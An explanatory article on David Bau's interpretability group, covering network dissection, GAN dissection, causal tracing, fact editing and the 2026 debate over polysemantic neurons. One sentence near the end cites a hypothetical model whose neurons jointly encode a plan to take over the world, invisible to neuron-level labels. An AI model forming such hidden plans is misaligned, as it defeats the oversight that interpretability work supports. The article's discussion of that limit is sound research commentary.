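# David Bau's interpretability group at Northeastern University: from network dissection to the National Deep Inference Fabric

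## The research group, its origins at MIT and the parts of a neural network

David Bau is an assistant professor at Northeastern University's Khoury College of Computer Sciences in Boston. He leads a research group in interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A neural network learns its internal calculations from data, so nobody can look up the reason for a given step in the source code. Bau's group locates pieces of these calculations in image generators and large language models, changes them to test what they do, and sometimes rewrites them. It also runs a shared computing service that other researchers can use for similar experiments.

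Bau told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, that many questions about a network come down to two: "what does it know, and what does it use?" Knowledge here means the information present in the network's pattern of activity, and use means the effect of that information on the network's decision. Bau raises another question on his lab's home page, *Knowing What Neural Networks Know*, where he describes a 2020 project on whether "a user can directly rewrite the rules of a model".

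### From MIT to Northeastern

According to his CV, Bau earned a degree in mathematics from Harvard and a master's in computer science from Cornell, then worked as a software engineer for about two decades, mainly at Microsoft, BEA Systems and Google. While at Cornell, he also wrote a textbook, *Numerical Linear Algebra*, with his adviser Lloyd Trefethen. In 2015 he began a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) under Antonio Torralba, who works on computer vision at its Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL).

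In a blog post titled *network dissection*, Bau (2017) announced his first paper on interpretability. He wrote that improvement begins with measurement, so he and his co-authors had looked for a way to measure how far people can interpret a network. The paper, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), attached labels such as "lamp" to single components of image classifiers. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) applied the approach to image generators and also switched components off and on. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) covered both classifiers and generators. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (Bau, Liu and colleagues, 2020) changed a generator's weights so that all its later images followed a new rule. *Dissection of Deep Neural Networks* (Bau, 2021), the thesis Bau submitted in August 2021,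 combines these four papers with a fifth about the objects that image generators leave out.

That same month, Bau (2021) announced in *Assistant Professor at NEU Khoury* that he would join Khoury College in the autumn of 2022. He spent the intervening year as a postdoctoral fellow in Martin Wattenberg's lab at Harvard.

The group's best-known work on language models spans Bau's move from MIT to Northeastern. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced where a model recalls a fact and introduced ROME, a method for writing a different fact into its weights. Bau shares first authorship with Kevin Meng, whom his CV lists among the undergraduates he supervised. Meng gave MIT as his address and Bau gave Northeastern, though Bau was already lecturing on "Tracing and Editing Large Models" in July 2022, before he started there. Another author, Yonatan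 Belinkov of the Technion in Israel, has remained a regular collaborator, and Bau lists ten peer-reviewed papers with him in *Publications*.

At Northeastern the group grew around doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows. Eric Todd and Arnab Sen Sharma are two of the eleven doctoral students on Bau's CV. Both worked with Byron Wallace, a Northeastern colleague, on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which describes a vector, extracted from a model, that makes the model carry out a task. Aaron Mueller, now a professor at Boston University, and Samuel Marks, now at the AI company Anthropic, came as postdoctoral fellows and worked on circuits, the connected sets of components behind a particular behaviour. Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman wrote a master's thesis under Bau on image generators. He and Alexander Loftus are joint first authors of *NNsight and NDIF*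 (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), which describes the group's software library and its shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Bau has directed NDIF since 2024 with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation.

| Paper | Published at | Authors' institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, *Network Dissection* | CVPR 2017 | MIT |
| Bau and colleagues, *GAN Dissection* | ICLR 2019 | MIT, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, IBM Research, Chinese University of Hong Kong |
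| Bau and colleagues, *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* | ECCV 2020 | MIT, Adobe Research |
| Bau and colleagues, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units* | PNAS 2020 | MIT, MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, IBM Research, Chinese University of Hong Kong, Adobe Research |
| Meng and colleagues, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* | NeurIPS 2022 | MIT, Northeastern, Technion |
| Todd and colleagues, *Function Vectors* | ICLR 2024 | Northeastern |
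| Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, *NNsight and NDIF* | ICLR 2025 | Northeastern, TU Clausthal, University of Hamburg |

MIT and its partners therefore deserve most of the credit for the basic ideas. They were already switching components off and on by 2018. ROME's method for inserting a fact adapts a formula that Bau, Liu and colleagues derived for image generators in 2020, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge.

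### Units and layers of an image network

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, applies a simple non-linear function, and passes the result on. After training, the weights are the same for every input, while the activations, the values a layer produces, vary with the input.

The image networks in the early papers are mostly convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small filters at every location in the picture. The layer's output is a stack of maps, one for each unit, also called a channel. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, a classifier that Bau and colleagues examined closely, has 256 units. If one of them responds to towers, a photograph of the Eiffel Tower will produce a map with high numbers where the tower stands and low numbers elsewhere. The map is usually much coarser than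 the photograph, so researchers have to enlarge it to compare the two. Units in AlexNet's lower layers mostly matched colours and textures, while the fifth had more units that detected objects and their parts.

A classifier turns an image into a label, whereas a generator produces an image from a list of random numbers. A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a generator trained alongside a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs. As the second network improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images. After training, only the generator is needed.

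Bau and colleagues describe a generator as two parts joined at a chosen layer. The first part turns the random vector $z$ into a stack of activation maps, $r = h(z)$, and the second turns those maps into the image, $x = f(r)$. The split is only notational, but it marks where an experimenter can intervene, by altering $r$ and then running the second part to see how the image changes.

### Tokens, hidden states, attention heads and MLP layers

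GPT-style language models are transformers, a type of network that processes text as a row of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. The prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has eight words, each counted here as one token for simplicity, although real models often split a rare name such as "Eiffel" into several. Given this prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and a well-trained model gives "Paris" a high probability.

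Inside the model, each token has a hidden state, a long vector that every layer updates. GPT-J, an open-weight model with six billion parameters on which the group has often worked, has 28 layers, so the eight-token prompt yields 224 hidden states after the initial embeddings, the vectors from which the tokens start. Meng and colleagues write the update as

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

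Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is what the layer's attention adds, and $m_i^{(l)}$ is what its multilayer perceptron (MLP) adds. Because the layers only add to it, the hidden state is a running total. A researcher can remove or replace one term without rebuilding the rest of the network.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads (16 in GPT-J). Each head assigns weights to the current token and the tokens before it, then brings over a mixture of their contents in proportion to those weights. The attention term in the equation is the sum of the heads' outputs. At "of", a head can use the hidden state at "Tower", but no head can use later tokens. This matters for the experiments because it means the hidden state at "Tower" is the same whether the rest of the prompt is about the city, the architect or the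 height. If that state contains "Paris", the model has retrieved the city before processing any of the later words that make it relevant.

An MLP layer processes each token's hidden state separately. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to restore the hidden state's original size. In GPT-2, an earlier model from OpenAI, the MLP layer works on the hidden state after attention has added its output. GPT-J runs attention and the MLP layer in parallel on the same incoming state. The tracing and editing methods work with either arrangement.

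Finally, the model converts the last layer's hidden state at "of" into probabilities for the next token. It uses only that vector, and the MLP layers don't move information between tokens, so whatever the model has computed about the tower at earlier positions must reach "of" through attention.

### Reading, intervening and the indirect effect

Suppose a researcher records the hidden state at the last token of hundreds of landmark names and trains a small classifier to predict each landmark's city from it. If the classifier does well on landmarks it was not trained on, the hidden state contains information correlated with the city. However, the model may not use that information to reach its answer. The classifier may also have learned to detect something that merely correlates with the city, such as the language of the landmark's name.

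The difficulty is even clearer in a generator, where the second half of the network receives only $r$. That means $r$ must contain enough information to determine every tree and door in the picture. Bau and colleagues point out that the question is how the layer encodes this information, not whether it is there. They also caution that a unit whose map closely follows an object may not cause the object to appear.

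An intervention changes an activation while the network runs, without changing the input or the weights, so any difference in the output results from that change. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting a unit to zero. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, an experimenter could take the hidden state at "Colosseum" in "The Colosseum is in the city of" and insert it at "Tower" in the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer shifts from "Paris" towards "Rome", the inserted state carries information about location that the model uses.

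Interventions also need careful interpretation. Objects in generated images tend to depend on several units, so removing one unit may change little even though it contributes. Setting a component to zero may give it a value it rarely produces in normal operation, and a spoiled output may then reflect general damage more than the loss of specific information.

To compare many components on one scale, the group uses the indirect effect. The idea comes from causal mediation analysis, a statistical framework for asking how much of a cause's influence passes through a given intermediate step. In the version of Meng and colleagues, the cause is the subject of the prompt, the result is the probability of the right answer, and the intermediate step is a single hidden state. The measurement takes three runs:

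1. The clean run processes the prompt as it stands, and the experimenter stores all the hidden states.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of "Eiffel Tower", so that the model loses part of the information about which landmark it is and "Paris" becomes less likely.
3. The restored run repeats the corrupted one with the same noise, except that the experimenter puts a single hidden state back to its clean value and lets the later layers compute from there.

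The total effect of the corruption is the probability that "Paris" loses. The indirect effect of the chosen state is the part that comes back:

$$\text{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Paris}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Paris})$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.45 after the state at "Tower" in a middle layer is restored. The total effect is 0.70 and the indirect effect of that state is 0.35, so restoring one vector out of 224 recovers half the lost probability. The input was equally noisy in the corrupted and restored runs, so the gain can only have come through the restored state.

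A single prompt may be a special case, so researchers average the effect over many. The indirect effects of different states do not add up to the total effect. Restoring one state also corrects what later layers compute from it, so adding the effects of two states on the same path counts the same information twice. The measure also works for other components and other kinds of corruption. For example, Todd and colleagues shuffle the answers in a prompt's worked examples and then replace the output of one attention head at a time.

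All these interventions last for only one run. The next time someone enters the prompt, the model completes it with "Paris" as before. To change the answer permanently, a researcher has to change the model's weights, and the question about rewriting a model's rules concerns this kind of change. Bau gives the example of a small edit to GPT-J that makes the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even in contexts very different from the sentence used for the edit. Meng and colleagues made such edits partly to test their own tracing results. They reasoned that if they had found where the model stores a fact, changing the weights there should replace that fact and leave others intact.

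## Labelling what a single unit responds to

Network dissection, the method of Bau's first interpretability paper, labels units using a fixed list of visual concepts. Researchers had previously shown people the image patches that activated a unit most strongly and asked what the patches had in common, but this became impractical as networks grew. Network dissection instead treats each unit as a rough segmentation model, one that marks which pixels of a picture belong to an object, and scores it against every concept on the list.

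### From activation map to label

The concepts come from Broden, a collection of photographs that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing datasets. Its 1,197 concepts include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels a concept occupies, but scene and texture labels cover the whole picture. An automatic rule adds one of eleven colour names to every pixel. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the left front leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

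For a given unit $k$, the procedure has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image $x$ through the network and store the unit's activation map.
2. Choose a threshold $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all locations in all images. Each unit gets its own threshold, because some units produce much larger numbers than others.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the annotated image, filling in the new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours. The pixels at or above $T_k$ form the unit's mask, $M_k(x)$.
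4. Compare the mask with the annotated area $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, and compute an overlap score.
5. Label the unit with the concept that scores highest. If the score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for that concept.

The overlap score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area that mask and concept share divided by the area that at least one of them covers:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

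Suppose a unit is active on 200 pixels, the concept "lamp" covers 300, and 100 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 200 + 300 − 100 = 400 pixels, so the score is 100/400 = 0.25. The method totals the pixels over the whole dataset before dividing, so a good match on a few pictures cannot produce a high score by itself.

The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. If the unit and the concept each cover 200 pixels, 16 shared pixels are enough (16/384 ≈ 0.042). Bau and colleagues chose the figure by convention and report that a different cut-off changes the number of detectors but leaves the ranking of networks much the same. The counts are therefore more useful for comparing networks than for estimating how many concepts one network has learned.

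### Detectors by layer, architecture and training task

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit of an AlexNet trained to classify scenes. They highlighted the active patches and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. They limited the comparison to units that people had already found interpretable. The longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), breaks the units down by kind of concept. The table leaves out the smaller groups of materials, parts and scenes.

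| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Object | Raters accept human label | Raters accept dissection label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Even in the fifth layer, where the method works best, raters accepted the automatic labels for only a little over half of the units. The 71% applies only to the 194 interpretable units, so raters accepted labels for about 138 of the layer's 256 units.

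Zhou and colleagues compare whole networks by counting unique detectors, the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the last convolutional layer matches. ResNet has the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks tend to score higher, though the measure may also favour networks with more units. When the researchers widened the fifth layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 units, its units matched many more concepts, but accuracy hardly changed. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 units added few concepts.

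The training task also affects which detectors a network develops. Networks that learned to classify scenes had more unique detectors than networks that learned to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a kitchen or a street involves recognising several objects in it. Networks trained without human labels, for instance by solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, developed many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no colour.

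A unit's label can also change during training. In one run, two units of the scene classifier first matched roads and later matched cars and airplanes. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its fifth layer kept their concept, while one unit switched from white dogs to waterfalls. The old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture.

In their 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues replaced the hand-made annotations with the output of a segmentation network that recognises 1,825 concepts, and they widened the active area to the top 1% of locations. They applied this version to VGG-16, a deeper scene classifier. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The units two layers earlier matched only 28 object classes but 25 parts.

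A unit with a low overlap score can still carry a good deal of information about its concept. Unit 150 of VGG-16 matched airplanes with a score of 0.09, although the network had learned categories such as "runway" and "hangar" and none of its training labels named an object. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on photographs from ImageNet, a separate dataset, and found that a simple threshold on its activation distinguished airplanes from other objects with 85.6% balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of airplanes correctly identified and the share of other pictures correctly rejected.

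The same procedure works on an image generator if the researcher compares each unit with the picture that the generator produces. In a GAN trained on kitchens, the fifth of 15 layers had the most matching units, with 19 that matched whole objects, 41 parts, 6 colours and one a material. Later layers, which are closer to the finished picture, had fewer units that matched objects and parts.

### The rotation test

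A layer with 256 units produces 256 numbers at each location, which can be read as the coordinates of a point, with one axis per unit. A concept such as "tree" might line up with one axis or with a direction that combines many units. Earlier work on image classifiers had reported that random combinations of units looked as interpretable as individual units. If that were generally true, there would be little reason to label individual units.

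Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes at random. With only two units, $u_1$ for trees and $u_2$ for buildings, a rotation by 45 degrees would replace them with

$$r_1 = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{u_2 - u_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new unit $r_1$ responds to trees and buildings alike. Yet no information is missing, since anyone can recover the old values, for example $u_1 = (r_1 - r_2)/\sqrt{2}$. In the real experiment the rotation $Q$ mixed all 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer. If $f$ is the network up to that layer and $g$ the remainder, then a modified remainder that first applies $Q^T$, the reverse rotation, gives exactly the original output:

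$$g(Q^T Q f(x)) = g(f(x))$$

After the rotation the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the axes turned further. Zhou and colleagues also checked that a network could learn from the rotated units. They froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the upper ones from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

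The test gives good evidence that training aligns concepts with single units more often than chance would. This is plausibly because the network applies its non-linear function to each unit separately, which gives single units a special role in the computation. However, the test compares units only with random directions. Some carefully chosen direction may match a concept better than any unit does, and researchers now search for such directions with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of features from a model's activations. The test also doesn't show whether the network uses a labelled unit for the concept in its label.

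Zhou and colleagues found a further reason for caution in the rotated layer, since a handful of striking examples can make almost any direction look meaningful. One mixture of units looked like a consistent detector of heads in its most strongly activating images, but its overlap score across the dataset was lower than that of the best single unit.

### How a label can mislead

Some concepts are missing from Broden. Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room, which has no everyday name, and the leg of a wooden stool, which is more specific than any label in the set. A unit that detects such a thing perfectly may get no label, or it may get the nearest available one. The procedure labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people saw windows.

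The procedure also keeps only the best label for each unit, even if several concepts pass the cut-off, so it describes some units poorly. In one layer of GoogLeNet, unit 225 responded to both horses and dogs, and unit 759 responded to both jets and white ellipsoids. The method may also find no detector for a concept that several units represent jointly.

The threshold also limits the label to the top 0.5% of a unit's activity. Zhou and colleagues examined two units originally labelled as matching paintings and horses. When they lowered the threshold to include more of each unit's activity, "brown" became the best label for both. This is partly arithmetic, because a mask that covers 0.5% of the area cannot score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of it, even if every active pixel lies on the concept. A tight threshold therefore works against widespread concepts such as colours. But the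 units did respond to brown things in general, which the original labels don't show.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, took this point further by examining how AlexNet units respond to whole photographs across the full range of activation. One unit seemed to detect Monarch butterflies, since 59 of the 60 photographs that activated it most were of Monarchs. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the test set, and 72 others did not activate the unit at all. When the researchers lowered the threshold to the point that best separated Monarchs from everything else, more than 99% of the photographs above it showed something other than a Monarch.

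That last figure sounds worse than it is because Monarchs made up fewer than 0.2% of the 721,536 photographs, so even a modest rate of false alarms produces far more false detections than correct ones. The separation score that Gale and colleagues report, 0.82, implies that the unit detected at least 82% of the Monarchs and gave false alarms on at most 18% of the other pictures. VGG-16's airplane unit probably has the same problem. If its miss rate equals its false-alarm rate, and airplanes account for two of ImageNet's 1,000 equally common classes, about 99% of the pictures above its threshold show no airplane. The two groups disagree mostly about what to call a "detector", which Gale and colleagues concede is a question of terminology. On the facts they report, a unit's activation is useful evidence that a concept is present but is rarely enough to establish it.

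### Labels longer than a word

Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas proposed one fix in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020). They kept the overlap score but allowed a label to be a logical formula that joins concepts with "and", "or" and "not". The search starts with the best single concepts, adds one concept to each, keeps the highest-scoring formulas and repeats until the formulas reach a maximum length.

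In an example with invented numbers, a unit like the one for horses and dogs is active on 200 pixels. Horses cover 150 pixels and dogs another 150, and the unit overlaps each by 80. Either label alone scores 80/270 ≈ 0.30, while "horse or dog" scores 160/340 ≈ 0.47. The formula describes more of what the unit does. But a formula can also accumulate exceptions without explaining them, because adding an unrelated concept raises the score whenever it covers enough of the remaining active pixels. The search still depends on the original list of concepts.

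Evan Hernandez, Sarah Schwettmann, Bau and colleagues dropped the list in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their method, MILAN, writes a phrase about the image regions where a unit is most active, having learned from descriptions that people wrote for such regions. It looks for the description $d$ that is much more likely given the regions $E$ than it would be in general, which means a high value of

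$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "objects" has a probability of 0.10 for these regions and 0.08 overall, while "dog ears" has 0.05 for the regions and 0.001 overall. "Objects" is the more likely phrase, but the method chooses "dog ears" because it is 50 times as likely as usual. This solves the problem of the missing label but not the problem of the threshold, because the description again comes from the strongest activations.

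Later methods allow a unit to have several separate descriptions. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus et al., 2025) does this for features of language models. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku et al., 2024) tries to split a unit with several meanings into purer features by finding the circuits that produce each one. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a system of language-model agents that breaks an explanation into small conditions that a test could refute, then groups similar ones. A single neuron may have one group for causation and another for the use of prepositions. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a version of the system produced about five groups per neuron.

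### The dispute over single-meaning neurons

In a language model, a neuron is one entry of the vector between an MLP layer's two weight matrices. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons because the concepts rarely occur together. On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, challenged this explanation in the essay "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything*.

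Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that made it a standard case of polysemanticity, and AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* still presents it that way. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that it also fires for pool tables, but not for the face of a dobermann or the shell of a snail.

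This explanation is better than "cat or car" because it predicts responses to things that are neither. Network dissection was unlikely to find it, since Broden has labels for objects but none for a generalised pose. The neuron could still be particularly sensitive to cats and cars, even if they share a shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron detects both, with the V shape as their common feature. A useful test would be whether other V-shaped objects activate it as strongly.

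Cammarata proposes that neurons in language models acquire related meanings as they generalise, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activation) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

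Some enthusiasts compared the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from 2023, when Cammarata worked on a similar project at OpenAI. Mowshowitz rightly objects that the two figures are not directly comparable. The older one is for GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model with 307,200 neurons. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each neuron, and 5,203 of the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activation. Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The sampling error is around four percentage points, but the change of standard adds more uncertainty, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description of that meaning predicts its activation poorly.

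Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, makes a related objection. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Cammarata can count the "do it yourself" neuron as having one meaning with offshoots, while a system like *NeuronScope* could divide it into several. Until both sides agree on how to count meanings, preferably by measuring how well a description predicts new activations, a percentage of readable neurons does little to resolve the disagreement. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the technical companion paper that might supply such measurements had not yet come out when IBTimes UK covered the dispute.

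Nanda also doubts that readable neurons would give researchers a complete picture of a model. In the example that Hindustan Times reports, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Researchers could label both neurons correctly and still miss the plan, because it would depend on what later layers do with the combination.

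## Testing units by switching them off and on

A unit whose map follows the trees in a picture may help to draw them, or it may just be active wherever trees appear. GAN Dissection, a method Bau and colleagues presented at ICLR 2019, distinguishes the two cases by changing units inside an image generator and measuring how much of the object remains. Bau and his co-authors also ran ablation tests on image classifiers. They ran the first in 2018, in response to a claim that units which respond mainly to one class matter no more to a network's accuracy than other units.

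### The procedure for an image generator

The generators in these experiments are Progressive GANs, each trained on one kind of scene, such as churches or conference rooms. Most of the interventions take place at the fourth layer, which has 512 units. Each unit's map there has only 8 × 8 locations, so one location corresponds to a patch of 32 × 32 pixels in the finished image. The procedure runs as follows:

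1. Generate a sample of images and run a segmentation network on them, which marks the pixels that belong to each of 336 object classes. Use the overlap score from network dissection to find the units that match each class.
2. Pick a class $c$, such as trees, and a set of units $U$ that may cause it.
3. Ablate the set by forcing its units to zero at chosen locations $P$, then let the remaining layers finish the image. Call the result $x_a$.
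4. Insert the set by forcing the same units to a high constant $k$ at the same locations. Call this image $x_i$. The constant gives each unit its average activation at places where the class is visible.
5. Segment both images and compare how much of the class they contain.

The comparison gives the average causal effect of the units on the class:

$$\delta_{U \to c} = \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}_{z,P}[s_c(x_a)]$$

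Here $s_c$ marks the pixels of class $c$, and $\mathbb{E}_{z,P}$ is the average over many images and locations. To put rare and common objects on one scale, the researchers divide the effect by the share of pixels that the class normally covers. In an invented example, trees cover 10% of the average image, 14% after insertion and 5% after ablation. The difference between insertion and ablation is 9 percentage points, and dividing by 10 gives a normalised effect of 0.9. Two sets of units can have the same effect even if one gets it mainly from what insertion adds and the other mainly from what ablation removes.

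Objects tend to depend on several units, so the choice of the set matters. There are more than $10^{35}$ ways to choose 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Bau and colleagues instead give each unit a setting $\alpha_u$ between 0 and 1 that controls how strongly they intervene on it. At the chosen locations, the partial interventions are

$$r_a = (1 - \alpha) \odot r, \qquad r_i = \alpha \odot k + (1 - \alpha) \odot r$$

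where $\odot$ multiplies unit by unit. For a unit with an activation of 4 and a constant of 10, a setting of 0.5 lowers the activation to 2 in the ablated image and raises it to 7 in the other. Gradient descent then adjusts all 512 settings to minimise

$$-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \lVert \alpha \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards a large causal effect. The second penalises large settings, which keeps the intervention small. The search starts from the overlap scores and concentrates on informative locations, because most of the sky in a church picture gives no information about doors. The researchers then keep the 20 units with the highest settings. They use the same number for every class to make comparisons fair, so 20 is not an estimate of how many units an object needs.

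### Trees, chairs and doors

In the church generator, ablating tree units removed trees and left the buildings intact. Ablating units chosen by the causal search removed more of the trees than ablating units chosen by overlap alone. Still, when Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 units with the highest overlap for trees in a 2020 paper, tree pixels fell by 53.3% across 10,000 images.

Where a tree disappeared, the altered image often showed walls and windows in its place. The researchers suggest that the generator had already computed the part of the building hidden behind the tree. Alternatively, the later layers, which ran after the ablation, may have filled the gap with a plausible wall. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but both imply that the generator has learned something about how buildings continue behind trees.

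Some objects were much harder to remove than others. In conference rooms, ablating a set of 20 units for people, curtains or windows erased most of those objects. Ablating the corresponding sets for tables and chairs made the furniture smaller or sparser but rarely eliminated it. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. Bau and colleagues propose that an object is hard to remove when the generator has learned that the scene always includes it. These examples fit that explanation, but the researchers didn't test it, for instance by training a generator on bedrooms without windows.

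To insert a door, they set 20 door units to their constants at a single location in the church generator. A door appeared on many buildings, and its size, orientation and style suited the wall. The intervention worked particularly well on top of a window, and it could enlarge an existing door. It produced almost nothing in the sky or on a tree.

To find out where the inserted signal went, the researchers measured the change it caused in each later layer. The change grew until the twelfth layer, and the effect on the fourteenth was larger near buildings than near trees or sky. The later layers therefore treat the same signal differently depending on its surroundings. Bau and colleagues interpret this as a learned rule about where doors belong. But the generator would hardly ever produce door units at full strength in the middle of the sky, so the missing door may partly reflect how the later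 layers handle unfamiliar input.

### Removing visual faults and painting with units

Some units are active where the generator makes mistakes. To find them, a person looked at the ten images that most activated each of the 512 units and flagged the 20 units whose images were most noticeably distorted, which took about ten minutes. Bau and colleagues then switched these units off and computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when they are more alike.

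| Intervention | FID | Judged more realistic than the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.16 | – |
| 20 flagged units ablated | 27.14 | 72.4% |
| 20 random units ablated | 43.17 | 49.9% |

The random units are a useful control because they show that removing 20 arbitrary units does not help. However, the researchers computed the distance on 10,000 images that strongly activated the flagged units. These images were likely to contain the faults, so the average image from this generator probably improved less.

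They also tried to find the faulty units automatically. For each unit, they computed the FID of the 10,000 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. The person had flagged ten of the 20 worst-scoring units.

GAN Paint is a drawing tool based on ablation and insertion. The user chooses a concept such as "tree" or "dome" and brushes over part of a generated image. At the brushed locations, drawing activates the 20 units with the highest overlap for that concept, and erasing sets them to zero. In one example from Bau and colleagues, a user painted a dome over a church's steeple, and the generator replaced the steeple and adjusted the surrounding pixels. MIT News reports that Bau called this one of the first times computer scientists could "paint with the neurons" of a network.

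Real photographs are harder to edit, because a generator cannot reproduce them exactly and the newly drawn pixels often clash with the rest of the picture. Bau, Strobelt and colleagues (2020) address both problems in *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* by adapting the generator to each photograph before editing it. Their system, GANpaint Studio, lets users upload a picture and remove chairs, add windows or change the season of the trees.

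### Objects that the generator leaves out

Dissection labels units by comparing them with the objects in generated images, so it cannot reveal an object that the generator never produces. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019), Bau, Zhu and colleagues looked for these omissions by segmenting 10,000 generated images and 10,000 real ones and comparing the area each object class covered. The church generator produced too few people, cars and fences. People were more common in the training photographs than some objects the generator did produce, such as fountains, so rarity doesn't explain the pattern.

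To summarise the differences, the researchers define the Fréchet Segmentation Distance:

$$\text{FSD} = \lVert \mu_g - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ contain the average number of pixels per class in the generated and training images, and the matrices $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how these pixel counts vary together. For bedrooms, the distance was 428.4 for an older generator called WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN. Two samples of real bedrooms differed by 5.57, so even StyleGAN's distance was well above sampling noise. StyleGAN generated about the right amount of beds and curtains but too few doors, wardrobes and people.

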